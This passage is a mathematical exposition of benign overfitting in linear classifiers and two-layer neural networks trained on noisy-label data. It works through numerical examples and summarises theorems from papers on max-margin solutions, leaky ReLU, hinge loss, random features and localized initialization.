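Both values of the true label $y$ are equally likely, and noise flips $y$ with probability $p$ to give the observed label $\hat y$. The vector $z$ is a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. The samples $z_i$ have length about $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal to each other and to $\mu$. The best classifier predicts the sign of $\mu\cdot x$.

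Suppose we classify by the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is simply the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their observed labels. If $n_c$ labels are correct and $n_f$ are flipped, then

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^n\hat y_ix_i=(n_c-n_f)\,\mu+\sum_{i=1}^n\hat y_iz_i .$$

The contributions along $\mu$ mostly have the same sign, so the length of their sum grows like $n$. The vectors $z_i$ point in different directions, so the length of their sum grows only like $\sqrt n$.

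With $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $n=100$, $\|\mu\|=20$ and 10 flipped labels, $w$ is the sum of $80\mu$, which has length 1,600, and a random part of length about 10,000. $w$ points about 81° away from $\mu$, but it still fits the training data and predicts well.

At a flipped training point $x_k$, the random part of $w$ contains the point's own vector $z_k$, so

$$\hat y_k\,(w\cdot x_k)\approx\|z_k\|^2-80\|\mu\|^2\approx1{,}000{,}000-32{,}000,$$

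give or take about 10,000 from the other points' noise. The result is positive, which means that $w$ reproduces the wrong label. At a new input, $w$ contains no matching vector. The product $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is then $80\|\mu\|^2=32{,}000$ plus a random term of typical size 10,000. The prediction is wrong only if the random term is more than three times its typical size and has the wrong sign, which happens for about 0.08% of new inputs.

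The signal is too weak to see in any single pair of inputs and stands out only in the sum over many pairs. It raises or lowers each pair's inner product by 400, while the random part has a typical size of 1,000.

In general, the signal on a new input is $(1-2p)\,n\|\mu\|^2$ and the random term is about $\sqrt{nd}$, provided that $n\|\mu\|^2$ is much smaller than $d$. Their ratio is $(1-2p)\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}$, so the clean test error is at most about

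$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(1-2p)^2\,n\|\mu\|^4}{2d}\Big).$$

The error is small when $n\|\mu\|^4\gg d$. In the example, $n\|\mu\|^4/d$ is 16. The table shows how sharply the error depends on the signal when the other numbers stay the same.

| $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | Signal on a new input | Typical random term | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 42% |
| 10 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 20 | 32,000 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
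| 30 | 72,000 | 10,000 | about $10^{-12}$ |

At $\|\mu\|=5$ the clusters hardly overlap, and a classifier that knew $\mu$ would misclassify about one input in 3.5 million. The sum misclassifies 42% because 100 examples are too few to estimate $\mu$ accurately in a million dimensions. When $\|\mu\|$ is above about 112, so that $80\|\mu\|^2$ exceeds 1,000,000, the signal is too strong for the sum to fit the flipped labels, and it predicts the correct labels for those training points.

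*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* uses this calculation to motivate its proofs and assumes $d\gg n^2$ so that the random part affects training points much more than new ones. The weaker condition $d\gg n$ is enough for the sum itself, but the proofs need $d\gg n^2$ to show that training produces a classifier similar to the sum.

### Why trained models resemble the sum

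By stationarity, the linear max-margin classifier is

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\hat y_ix_i,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

so it differs from the sum only in its multipliers $\lambda_i$. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal in the worst-case sense, these multipliers are almost equal. To see why, suppose every input has squared length $L$, and let $q$ be $n$ times the largest overlap.

Consider the point with the largest multiplier, $\lambda_{\max}$. Its own term contributes $\lambda_{\max}L$ to its output, and the other points can subtract at most $q\lambda_{\max}L$. If the remainder exceeded 1, complementary slackness would force $\lambda_{\max}$ to be zero, a contradiction. Hence

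$$\lambda_{\max}\le\frac1{L(1-q)} .$$

On the other hand, every point needs an output of at least 1, and the other points can contribute at most $q\lambda_{\max}L$ to it. The point's own term has to supply the rest, which gives

$$\lambda_i\ge\frac1L\Big(1-\frac q{1-q}\Big).$$

The largest multiplier is therefore at most $1/(1-2q)$ times the smallest, so at $q=0.01$ they differ by at most about 2%. This is called a diagonal dominance argument because each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

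In the example with a million dimensions, $q$ is about 0.4, so the bound allows a ratio of about 5. The actual ratio is about 1.1, because most of the interference cancels. The max-margin classifier gives flipped points about 6% more weight than correct ones, which raises the clean test error only from 0.08% to 0.09%.

### Leaky ReLU networks

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, extended this argument to two-layer networks with the leaky ReLU activation

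$$\phi(t)=\max\{t,\gamma t\},\qquad0<\gamma<1 .$$

The network has no biases, and its output weights stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Let $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ be the lengths of the shortest and longest inputs. Theorem 3.2 assumes that

$$R_{\min}^2\ge\frac3{\gamma^3}\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{R_{\min}^2}\;n\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j| .$$

For inputs of equal length, this means that $q\le\gamma^3/3$. Every KKT point of the max-margin problem then has the following properties:

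- Every multiplier satisfies $\dfrac1{2R_{\max}^2}<\lambda_i<\dfrac3{2\gamma^2R_{\min}^2}$.
- The output on every training point is exactly 1 or $-1$, with the sign of its observed label, so all margins are equal.
- All neurons with positive output weights share one weight vector $v$, and all neurons with negative output weights share another, $u$. The matrix of input weights therefore has rank at most two.
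- The decision boundary is linear, so some vector $a$ satisfies $\operatorname{sign}N(x)=\operatorname{sign}(a\cdot x)$ for every $x$.
- The KKT point is the unique global optimum.

Frei and colleagues also prove that gradient flow reaches a low enough loss from any starting point. This closes two gaps in the general theory, which assumes a low loss and guarantees only a KKT point.

The proof again compares each example's own term with the rest. For inputs of squared length $L$, let $\Lambda_i$ be $\lambda_i$ times the average slope of the neurons on $x_i$, which lies between $\gamma$ and 1. Example $i$ raises its own output in the direction of its label by at least $\gamma L\Lambda_i$, while the others change it by at most $qL\Lambda_{\max}$. For the example with the largest $\Lambda_i$, complementary slackness gives

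$$(\gamma-q)\,L\Lambda_{\max}\le1 .$$

Since $q\le\gamma/3$, this limits $\Lambda_{\max}$ to $3/(2\gamma L)$ and every $\lambda_i$ to $3/(2\gamma^2L)$. The other examples then contribute at most $\gamma^2/2$ of the output at any point. More than half of the required output must come from the point's own term, so $\lambda_i$ is at least $1/(2L)$.

With both bounds, we can work out which inputs activate each neuron. In the pre-activation of any neuron at $x_i$, the term from $x_i$ is at least $\gamma/(2\sqrt m)$ in size, and the other terms together cannot exceed that. So every neuron with a positive output weight has a positive pre-activation on all examples labelled $+1$ and a negative one on all examples labelled $-1$. All these neurons have the same slope on each example, and stationarity then gives them the same weight vector:

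$$v=\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big(\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i=1}\lambda_ix_i-\gamma\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i=-1}\lambda_ix_i\Big).$$

The formula for $u$ swaps the two groups. If half the neurons have each sign, the network's output is proportional to $\phi(v\cdot x)-\phi(u\cdot x)$. Because $\phi$ is increasing, this has the same sign as $(v-u)\cdot x$, and $v-u$ is proportional to $\sum_i\lambda_i\hat y_ix_i$. So the network makes the same predictions as a weighted version of the sum.

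The lower bound on the slope is essential because an ordinary ReLU neuron can be inactive on an example and then receive no term from it. The theorem also requires far more dimensions when the slope is small. For 100 random points on the sphere, it needs about 100 million dimensions at $\gamma=0.5$ and nearly two trillion at $\gamma=0.1$.

A linear boundary through the origin works well for two opposite clusters, but it misclassifies exactly half of the sphere when the true label is $+1$ everywhere. Leaky ReLU networks without biases have such a boundary whenever the theorem applies, so they fail on this task.

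### How well do these networks predict?

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that a network trained on noisy clusters can overfit benignly. They used ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss and a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU. Labels can be wrong more often for some inputs than for others, as long as the average noise rate is at most $p$. With high probability, the trained network fits all the observed labels, and its error against noisy test labels is at most

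$$p+2\exp\Big(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{Cd}\Big),$$

where $C$ is a constant. This has the same form as the calculation for the sum. For Gaussian clusters with independent label flips, no method can achieve a better rate, apart from the constant in the exponent.

The main assumptions are that $\|\mu\|^2$ is at least of order $\log n$, that $p$ is below a small constant, and that

$$d\ge C\max\{n\|\mu\|^2,\;n^2\log(n/\delta)\},$$

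where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. The number of neurons can be anything, but the step size and the initial weights must be small.

The smoothed activation is not homogeneous, so the theorem about KKT points does not apply, and the proof instead follows training from start to finish. Each gradient step weights example $i$ by $g_i=1/(1+e^{\hat y_iN(x_i)})$, which is larger for examples that the network fits poorly. The flipped examples, which disagree with the majority, could therefore receive most of the weight. Near-orthogonality prevents this because a large weight on one example mainly raises that example's own margin, which soon brings its weight back towards the others. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett show that the ratio of any two weights stays below a constant throughout training. This constant is more than $16/\gamma^2$, which helps to explain why the theorem allows only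 a small, unspecified noise rate.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* instead starts from the limit of training and derives explicit bounds on the noise rate. If no multiplier exceeds $\tau$ times any other, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones whenever $(1-p)>\tau p$, or equivalently $p<1/(1+\tau)$. For the linear max-margin classifier, $\tau$ approaches 1 as the data become more orthogonal, and the theorem allows noise rates up to 49%. For leaky ReLU networks, $\tau$ approaches $1/\gamma^2$, and the theorem allows noise rates up to $0.49\gamma^2$, which is about 12% at $\gamma=0.5$ but only 0.5% at $\gamma=0.1$.

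The paper also covers $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, each with its own label. If all the centres have length $\|\mu\|$, the exponent becomes $n\|\mu\|^4/(C'k^2d)$ for a constant $C'$. The factor $k^2$ appears because only about $n/k$ examples contribute to each centre, while all $n$ contribute noise.

In another setting, the label is the sign of one high-variance coordinate. If that coordinate has variance $d^\rho$ and all others have variance 1, the paper proves benign overfitting for $\tfrac12<\rho<1$ and $d$ at least of order $n^{1/(1-\rho)}$, up to logarithmic factors. The excess error shrinks only as $d^{-(\rho-1/2)}$, because some inputs lie close to the boundary and carry very little signal. At $\rho=0.75$, 100 examples require about 100 million dimensions and give an excess error of about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

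### Gradient descent with ordinary ReLU

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) analyses gradient descent without smoothing the activation. The paper again assumes that $n$ times the largest overlap is below a small constant. It describes the trained weights by their stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 if all neurons have parallel weight vectors.

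For leaky ReLU, the stable rank tends to 1 within each group of neurons that share an output sign, but convergence is slow, at a rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. This limit agrees with the result for gradient flow, where each group ends up with a single weight vector. For ordinary ReLU, Kou and colleagues prove only that the stable rank stays below a constant. When the inputs are exactly orthogonal, ReLU's stable rank tends to about 2.

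The value 2 comes from the random starting weights. A neuron with a positive output weight starts active on about half of the positively labelled examples and ends up as roughly the sum of those examples. The coefficients therefore form a table in which about half the entries are zero and the rest are nearly equal. The squared entries of a large table like this sum to about twice its largest squared singular value. So ReLU neurons with the same output sign share a large component but do not become identical.

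For both activations, the training loss falls like $1/t$, and all training points approach the same margin relative to the size of the weights. For ReLU, a network with on the order of $\log n$ neurons starts with a suitable active neuron for every example, and near-orthogonality keeps such a neuron active, as in the proof by Dana and colleagues.

These results concern the trained weights, not the test error. The experiments on synthetic data used 10 points from two Gaussian clusters in 784 dimensions. The stable rank fell faster, and to lower values, when the slope $\gamma$ was larger. But the cluster centres were about 0.28 from the origin, so even the best classifier would be right only about 61% of the time. The experiments therefore could not test benign overfitting.

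Kou and colleagues found that low rank depended on the initial weights when they trained on real images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Frei and colleagues found the same with ReLU networks of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10. The stable rank never fell below 74 with standard initial weights, but it fell to 3.25 with weights 50 times smaller. Test accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so low rank does not seem to explain how well these networks generalised.

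### Hinge loss can leave the noise unfitted

Under the logistic loss, every example continues to influence training. The hinge loss, $\max\{0,1-\hat yN(x)\}$, is zero once an example has a margin of 1, so that example stops affecting training. The ratio between two examples' weights can therefore be infinite, and the argument used for the logistic loss no longer works. George, Murray and colleagues (2023) instead counted how often correct and flipped examples update each neuron, in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*.

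Their inputs have length 1, and a share $s$ of each squared length lies along the signal direction. In the cluster model, $s$ is about $\|\mu\|^2/d$. They prove that three outcomes are possible:

- If the signal is too weak, the network fits all labels but predicts poorly.
- If it is moderate, the network fits all labels and predicts well.
- If it is too strong, the network predicts well but never fits the flipped labels.

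In the last case, a flipped example can end up with no active neurons, so the network outputs zero on it and no gradient remains to correct the error.

The theorem for benign overfitting requires $s$ to be at most of order $1/n$ and at least of order $\sqrt{\log n/d}$. Both conditions can hold only if $d$ is at least of order $n^2\log n$. When they hold, the clean test error is at most $e^{-cds^2}$ for some constant $c$. In terms of the cluster model, the exponent is of order $\|\mu\|^4/d$, which is smaller by a factor of $n$ than in the result for the logistic loss. In the example with $\|\mu\|=20$, this quantity is 0.16, compared with 16 for the logistic loss, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

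### What happens as the signal grows

Unlike the plain sum, the max-margin classifier can still fit the noise when the signal is very strong. Hashimoto and colleagues studied this case for linear classifiers, under the weak moment conditions described earlier. A short calculation explains their result. Suppose the vectors $z_i$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are exactly orthogonal to each other and to $\mu$, and write

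$$w=\frac{a}{\|\mu\|^2}\,\mu+v,\qquad v\perp\mu .$$

The signal part changes the output by $a$ in the direction of the true label. To bring every margin to 1, $v$ has to contribute $1-a$ at each correctly labelled point and $1+a$ at each flipped one. The squared norm is then

$$\|w\|^2=\frac{a^2}{\|\mu\|^2}+\frac nd\Big[(1-p)(1-a)^2+p(1+a)^2\Big],$$

and it is smallest at

$$a=(1-2p)\,\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{d+n\|\mu\|^2} .$$

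When the signal is weak, $a$ is close to zero and the fit comes almost entirely from the individual vectors $z_i$. This changes around $\|\mu\|^2\approx d/n$, which is $\|\mu\|=100$ in the example. When the signal is much stronger, $a$ approaches $1-2p$, the value of the bias in the earlier linear model with constant labels. The direction $\mu$ then acts as a bias whose sign depends on the cluster.

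At that point the flipped labels limit how accurate the classifier can become. The stronger the signal in $w$, the larger $v$ must be to overturn it at the flipped points, and $v$ also adds a random term to the classifier's output on new inputs. With 10% of labels flipped, 100 examples and a million dimensions, the signal is at most about 133 times the typical random term. At $\|\mu\|=1{,}000$ the ratio is 131, compared with about 995 if no labels are flipped. The multipliers also become unequal, with flipped points receiving up to nine times the weight of correct ones. This is why proofs that rely on nearly equal multipliers must assume that $d$ is larger than $n\|\mu\|^2$.

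Hashimoto and colleagues prove bounds of the same form. For isotropic noise vectors of roughly equal length, the error exceeds the noise rate $p$ by at most a constant times

$$\frac1{(1-2p)^2}\Big(\frac{pn}d+\frac1{\|\mu\|^2}+\frac d{n\|\mu\|^4}\Big).$$

Without noise, the error tends to zero as $\|\mu\|$ grows, but noise adds the term $pn/d$, which remains however strong the signal is. Lower bounds for a narrower class of distributions confirm that this difference does not come from the method of proof.

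The difference matters little for Gaussian data in the dimensions these theorems cover, where $d$ is much larger than $n^2$. In that range $pn/d$ is below $1/n$, and Gaussian tails make the actual error exponentially small. The difference matters more for heavy-tailed inputs, whose random terms are sometimes very large.

The theorems also give a threshold for the signal strength $\|\mu\|$. For Gaussian $z$, a fixed noise rate and $d\gg n^2$, overfitting is benign if $\|\mu\|$ is much larger than $(d/n)^{1/4}$ and not benign if $\|\mu\|$ is at most of that order. In the example, $(d/n)^{1/4}$ is 10, and at $\|\mu\|=10$ the sum misclassifies 21% of new inputs. Without label noise, near-orthogonality is unnecessary if $\|\mu\|$ is more than a certain constant times the length of the longest $z_i$, because a separate geometric argument then bounds the error.

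### Labels that no linear rule can predict

An XOR-type problem has four clusters, centred at $\mu_1$, $-\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are orthogonal and equally long. The true label is $+1$ for the first pair and $-1$ for the second. Since $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have the same label, every linear boundary through the origin gives 50% error.

Frei and colleagues point out that their theorem implies failure here. If the clusters are not too far apart and $d\gg n^2$, the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so gradient flow leads a leaky ReLU network to a linear boundary. The network fits every training label but classifies only half of new inputs correctly, whatever its width or starting weights. A wide enough leaky ReLU network could represent the correct rule, but gradient flow does not find it.

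In the sum $\sum_i\hat y_ix_i$, the contributions from $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ cancel. To avoid this, some neurons would have to respond to one of these clusters but not the other. But each example's own noise vector dominates the pre-activations, so neurons with positive output weights respond the same way to all examples labelled $+1$, whichever cluster they come from.

*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) proves that a different network can succeed. Each input consists of two patches of $d$ numbers, in random order. One patch contains only the signal, which is $\pm(a+b)$ for label $+1$ or $\pm(a-b)$ for label $-1$, where $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal vectors. The other contains only Gaussian noise, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction orthogonal to both $a$ and $b$. A small fraction of the labels are flipped at random.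 The network applies every ReLU neuron to each patch separately and adds up the results.

Separating the patches solves the cancellation problem. When a neuron processes the signal patch, no noise vector can determine whether it is active. Some neurons are initially active on $a+b$ and others on $-(a+b)$, so the network can learn both. The network fits the flipped labels through the noise patches, which are nearly orthogonal.

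Let $\|\mu\|$ be the length of the signal patch. For some positive constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, the error exceeds the noise rate by at most $\exp(-C_2n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4d))$ if $n\|\mu\|^4\ge C_1\sigma^4d$, and by at least a constant if $n\|\mu\|^4\le C_3\sigma^4d$. Apart from constants, this threshold is the same as for two opposite clusters, so the non-linear rule does not require a stronger signal. The main result assumes that the cosine of the angle between $a+b$ and $a-b$ is between 0 and $\tfrac12$, and a further result covers much smaller angles.

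The proof still requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$ and at least of order $n\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$, up to logarithms. It also assumes that signal and noise are in separate patches of the input, so it does not show that a fully connected ReLU network would learn the four clusters when signal and noise are added together.

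## Can the required dimension be lowered?

Most of the neural-network theorems so far require $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, usually with a logarithmic factor. In *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) argue that this requirement makes the theorems a poor explanation of benign overfitting in practice. They replace the pairwise condition on the overlaps with a bound on the network's norm, so $d$ only needs to be proportional to $n$, but the signal has to be stronger.

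### Comparing the network with a linear separator

Their inputs have the form

$$x=\sqrt s\,y\,v+\sqrt{1-s}\,z,$$

where $y$ is the true label, $v$ is a fixed unit vector and $z$ is Gaussian with variance $1/d$ in every direction perpendicular to $v$. About a share $s$ of each squared length therefore lies along the signal direction. Exactly $k$ of the $n$ training labels are wrong. Because $z$ has no component along $v$, the sign of $v\cdot x$ is always the true label, however weak the signal is.

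The network has two layers, leaky ReLU neurons with slope $\gamma$ and no biases. Its output weights stay fixed at $\pm1$, and gradient descent on the hinge loss trains the rest. Let $w^*$ be the max-margin linear classifier for the same data. A leaky ReLU network can reproduce the function $w^*\cdot x$ exactly, since $\phi(t)-\phi(-t)=(1+\gamma)t$. Spreading the work evenly over $m$ neurons gives this network a norm of

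$$\frac{2\|w^*\|}{(1+\gamma)\sqrt m}.$$

Karhadkar and colleagues prove that gradient descent fits every label with a margin of at least 1 and ends with a weight norm of at most $C\|w^*\|/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. They call this approximate margin maximisation. The result requires small initial weights, a small step size and linearly separable training data, but no condition on the overlaps.

The proof adapts the classical argument for the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers. It tracks two quantities: the squared norm of the weights, and their alignment with $w^*$, which is the sum of $\pm w_j\cdot w^*$ over the neurons. Only examples with a margin below 1 affect the hinge loss. Each time gradient descent uses one of them, the alignment grows by at least $\eta m\gamma$, where $\eta$ is the step size, while the squared norm grows by at most $4\eta$. After $U$ such corrections,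 the alignment is at least $\eta m\gamma U$ and the norm is at most $\sqrt{4\eta U}$, if we ignore the initial weights. But the alignment can never exceed $\sqrt m\,\|w^*\|$ times the norm, so

$$U\le\frac{4\|w^*\|^2}{\eta m\gamma^2}.$$

Training therefore stops, and the trained network's norm is at most $4\|w^*\|/(\gamma\sqrt m)$. At $\gamma=0.5$, this bound is six times the norm of the network that reproduces $w^*\cdot x$. As in the earlier theorems for leaky ReLU, the positive slope is essential because it makes every neuron respond to every example.

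### From the norm to the test error

The rest of the proof resembles the one for noisy labels on the sphere, with the signal direction replacing the biases. It is easiest to follow for a linear classifier $w=\frac{a}{\sqrt s}v+u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. The signal part adds $a$ to the output in the direction of the true label. Suppose the norm of $w$ is at most $M$ times that of $w^*$.

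First, $w^*$ cannot be very long. We can fit the data by setting $a=1$ and choosing $u$ so that it adds 2 in the direction of the wrong label at each flipped point and nothing at the other points. The squared norm of this solution is at most a constant times $1/s+k$, as long as $s$ is not close to 1. Such a $u$ exists, and is short enough, if the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of the vectors $z_i$ lie between two positive constants. For Gaussian vectors this holds once $d$ is a large enough multiple of $n$. The eigenvalues do not have to be close to 1, and this step does not need a bound on individual overlaps.

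Suppose $a<\tfrac12$. Then $u$ must contribute at least $\tfrac12$ at each of the $n-k$ correctly labelled points, which requires $\|u\|^2$ to be at least of order $n$. If $k$ is a small fraction of $n$ and $s$ is at least of order $1/k$, this exceeds the upper bound of order $M^2(1/s+k)$. So $a\ge\tfrac12$. On a new input, $u$ contributes a random term of typical size at most $\|u\|/\sqrt d$, which is of order $M\sqrt{k/d}$.

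For the leaky ReLU network, the theorem says that if

$$d\ge C_1n,\qquad k\le c_1\gamma^2n,\qquad s\ge\frac{C_2}{k},$$

then, with high probability over a large enough training set, the clean test error is at most $e^{-c_2\gamma^2d/k}$. A matching result shows that the error is also at least $e^{-C_3d/(\gamma k)}$ when $k$ is not too small.

This lower bound qualifies the claim that $d$ proportional to $n$ is enough. If $d/n$ and the noise rate stay fixed as $n$ grows, then $d/k$ also stays fixed, where $k$ is the number of wrong labels, and the error does not tend to zero. A large enough fixed ratio makes the error as small as we like, but the overfitting is still tempered under the definition used here. It becomes benign if $d$ grows faster than $k$.

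### How strong must the signal be?

Karhadkar and colleagues prove that overfitting is harmful when the signal is very weak. If $s$ is at most a constant times $\gamma^3/d$, the network fits all the labels but its clean test error is at least $\tfrac18$. Using the signal direction to supply even half of the required output would require a squared norm of $1/(4s)$, which is at least of order $d$ and exceeds the norm bound. The vectors $z_i$ therefore supply nearly all of the output, even on correctly labelled points, and they do not help on new inputs.

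The theorems leave a gap between $1/d$ and $1/k$. The table shows what happens there for the smallest-norm linear interpolator, calculated with $n=1{,}000$, $d=10{,}000$ and 100 flipped labels. These data are far from meeting the worst-case condition for near-orthogonality, since $n$ times the largest overlap is about 50.

| Signal share $s$ | Comparison | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $1/d$ | 40% |
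| 0.0003 | $1/\sqrt{nd}$ | 23% |
| 0.001 | $1/n$ | 4% |
| 0.01 | $1/k$ | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | | 0.004% |

The error begins to fall quickly when $s$ is around $1/\sqrt{nd}$. The theorems for nearly orthogonal clusters have the same threshold. In those theorems $s$ is about $\|\mu\|^2/d$, so their condition $n\|\mu\|^4\gg d$ becomes $s\gg1/\sqrt{nd}$.

So the new theorem lowers the required dimension but covers only strong signals. In the earlier example with a million dimensions, 100 examples and 10 flipped labels, the signal $\|\mu\|=20$ corresponds to $s=0.0004$. The theorem doesn't cover this example because it would require $s$ to be of order 0.1, even though the max-margin classifier was wrong on only 0.09% of new inputs. The result of George and colleagues for ordinary ReLU covers the opposite range, where $s$ is at most of order $1/n$.

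### More examples than dimensions

Karhadkar and colleagues still need linearly separable training data, but data with noisy labels are usually not linearly separable when $n$ is much larger than $d$. A nonlinear model can fit such data because it works with features of the inputs, and these features can be nearly orthogonal even when the inputs are not.

Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Overparameterized Random Feature Regression with Nearly Orthogonal Data*, study a two-layer network whose first-layer weights stay at their random Gaussian values. Only the output weights are trained, by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. The penalty can be zero. If the number of neurons is much larger than $n$, the model makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression, where the similarity of two inputs is the average product of a random neuron's outputs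 on them. For inputs of length 1 with overlap $t$, this similarity is a power series

$$K(t)=\sum_{r=0}^\infty c_r\,t^r,\qquad c_r\ge0 .$$

For ReLU neurons without biases it begins

$$K(t)\approx0.159+0.25\,t+0.080\,t^2+0.0066\,t^4+\dots,$$

and $K(1)=\tfrac12$.

The term $t^r$ is the inner product of two vectors, each containing all products of $r$ coordinates of one input. For random points on the sphere, $t$ typically has size about $d^{-1/2}$, so $t^r$ has size about $d^{-r/2}$. High powers are therefore tiny for different inputs, but they always equal 1 when an input is paired with itself.

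In the earlier example of a million points in 10,000 dimensions, no linear model can fit arbitrary labels. But the fourth power of an overlap has a root-mean-square size of about $10^{-7}$, so if we replace every entry of the Gram matrix with its fourth power, the squared differences from the identity matrix sum to about 0.01. The million points are therefore nearly orthogonal in the degree-four features.

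Wang and Zhu turn this into a definition. Let $\ell$ be the smallest degree for which the matrix of $(\ell+1)$th powers approaches the identity as $n$ grows, measured by the sum of squared differences. Let $G^{(r)}$ be the matrix of $r$th powers of the inner products. The kernel matrix is then approximately

$$\sum_{r=0}^{\ell}c_r\,G^{(r)}+\kappa I,\qquad\kappa=\sum_{r>\ell}c_r .$$

Ridge regression adds $\kappa I$ to the kernel matrix, so the high-degree terms act as a built-in penalty even when training includes no explicit one. In the example, $\ell=3$ and $\kappa$ is about 0.011 for ReLU.

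This allows the model to fit noise, as its output $\sum_i\alpha_iK(x\cdot x_i)$ shows. On a new input, the terms above degree $\ell$ are negligible, and the model behaves like a polynomial of degree $\ell$ fitted with a ridge penalty, which does not follow each wrong label. At the training input $x_i$, the high-degree terms add $\kappa\alpha_i$, exactly the amount needed to reach the recorded label. Each point again has its own direction, this time in feature space.

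How much harm remains depends on where $n$ lies between powers of $d$. Wang and Zhu cite a result for sub-Gaussian data in which the error due to noise is at most of order

$$\frac{d^{\,j}}n+\frac n{d^{\,j+1}}$$

for $n$ between $d^{\,j}$ and $d^{\,j+1}$. With a million points in 10,000 dimensions, this is 0.02, ignoring constants. Near a whole power of $d$ the expression is about 1, and for points on the sphere the noise does real damage there.

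The built-in penalty also limits what the model can learn. Suppose the true label is a fixed nonlinear function of $\beta\cdot x$, with $\beta$ a random Gaussian vector. Wang and Zhu prove that the squared error is at least the part of that function above degree $\ell$, and $\ell$ is lower when the inputs are more orthogonal. If $d$ is much larger than $n^2$, then $\ell=0$, and the model can learn nothing beyond a constant. This is the same loss of signal seen earlier for linear models with isotropic inputs.

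For $n$ of order $d^{\,h}$ on the sphere, the definition gives $\ell=\lfloor2h\rfloor$, which is $2h$ rounded down. Wang and Zhu print $2\lfloor h\rfloor$, which is too small whenever the fractional part of $h$ is at least one half. At $h=1.75$, for example, their formula gives $\ell=2$ instead of 3, but the sum of squared differences for the third powers grows like $d^{1/2}$.

Kernel methods also apply to deep networks in the lazy regime, where training barely moves the weights. *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the kernel is larger on average for two inputs with the same true label than for two with different ones. Its bound on the error against noisy labels is the noise rate plus a term that shrinks exponentially with $n^2$, with everything else fixed. However, the exponent also contains the inverse square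 of the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with the input. Fitting a wrong label close to correctly labelled points makes that constant large, so the condition on averages alone does not guarantee a small error.

### Separating points by location

When $d$ is fixed and $n$ grows, no finite set of powers is enough, because some inputs come arbitrarily close to each other. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) nevertheless proves benign overfitting for inputs uniform on the sphere in any fixed dimension $d\ge2$. The networks in this paper separate training points by location, whatever the angles between them.

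The setting is regression with squared loss and labels between $-1$ and 1. Excess risk is the mean squared difference between the network's output and the average label at the same input. With $\pm1$ labels and noise rate $p$, this average is $\pm(1-2p)$, so the clean test error is at most the excess risk divided by $(1-2p)^2$.

Everything depends on the starting weights. A small fraction of the neurons start with Gaussian weights and can respond to large regions of the sphere. Each of the others starts out active only on a tiny cap around a random centre. The caps have radius $R/2$, where

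$$R=\frac12\Big(\frac{\delta}{3n^2}\Big)^{1/(d-1)}$$

and $\delta$ is a small failure probability. The $n^2$ makes the caps small enough that, with high probability, no cap contains two training points.

The kernel matrix for this network is proportional to $G_*+\kappa I$, where $G_*$ comes from the Gaussian neurons and $\kappa I$ from the local ones. It has the same form as the matrix for random features, but the designer of the network chooses $\kappa$. As training proceeds, the combined output of the Gaussian neurons approaches a ridge regression with penalty $\kappa/n$, and the local neurons add a narrow spike at each training point to make up the difference between the regression and the label. If $\kappa$ grows with $n$ but more slowly than $n$, the ridge regression converges to the true average label.

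The spikes add almost no error on new inputs. With 1,000 points on an ordinary sphere and the schedule $\delta=1/\log(n+e)$, where $e\approx2.718$, $R$ is about 0.0001 and the spikes together cover about three millionths of the surface. Park and colleagues prove that the training error and the excess risk stay small at all sufficiently late times, and that the parameters converge to a network that fits every label exactly.

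The theorem requires a very wide network. Each cap covers only about $1/n^2$ of the sphere, up to a factor of $\delta$, so the network needs far more than $n^2$ neurons for every training point to have one nearby. The proof requires a much larger width to keep the network close to its kernel approximation throughout training. For $d=3$ and the schedule with the best stated rate, the sufficient width is of order $n^{10}$, up to logarithms. With 1,000 points, that is $10^{30}$ neurons, ignoring constants. Training time grows like $n^3$.

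Park and colleagues computed the kernel limit for $d=3$ rather than training such networks. The mean excess risk fell from 14% of the noise variance at $n=250$ to 0.6% at $n=4{,}000$. This result does not conflict with the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues saw in 10 dimensions, because ordinary initial weights contain no such caps. It is not known whether training can develop localised neurons from an initialisation that does not depend on $n$.

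### Do real images qualify?

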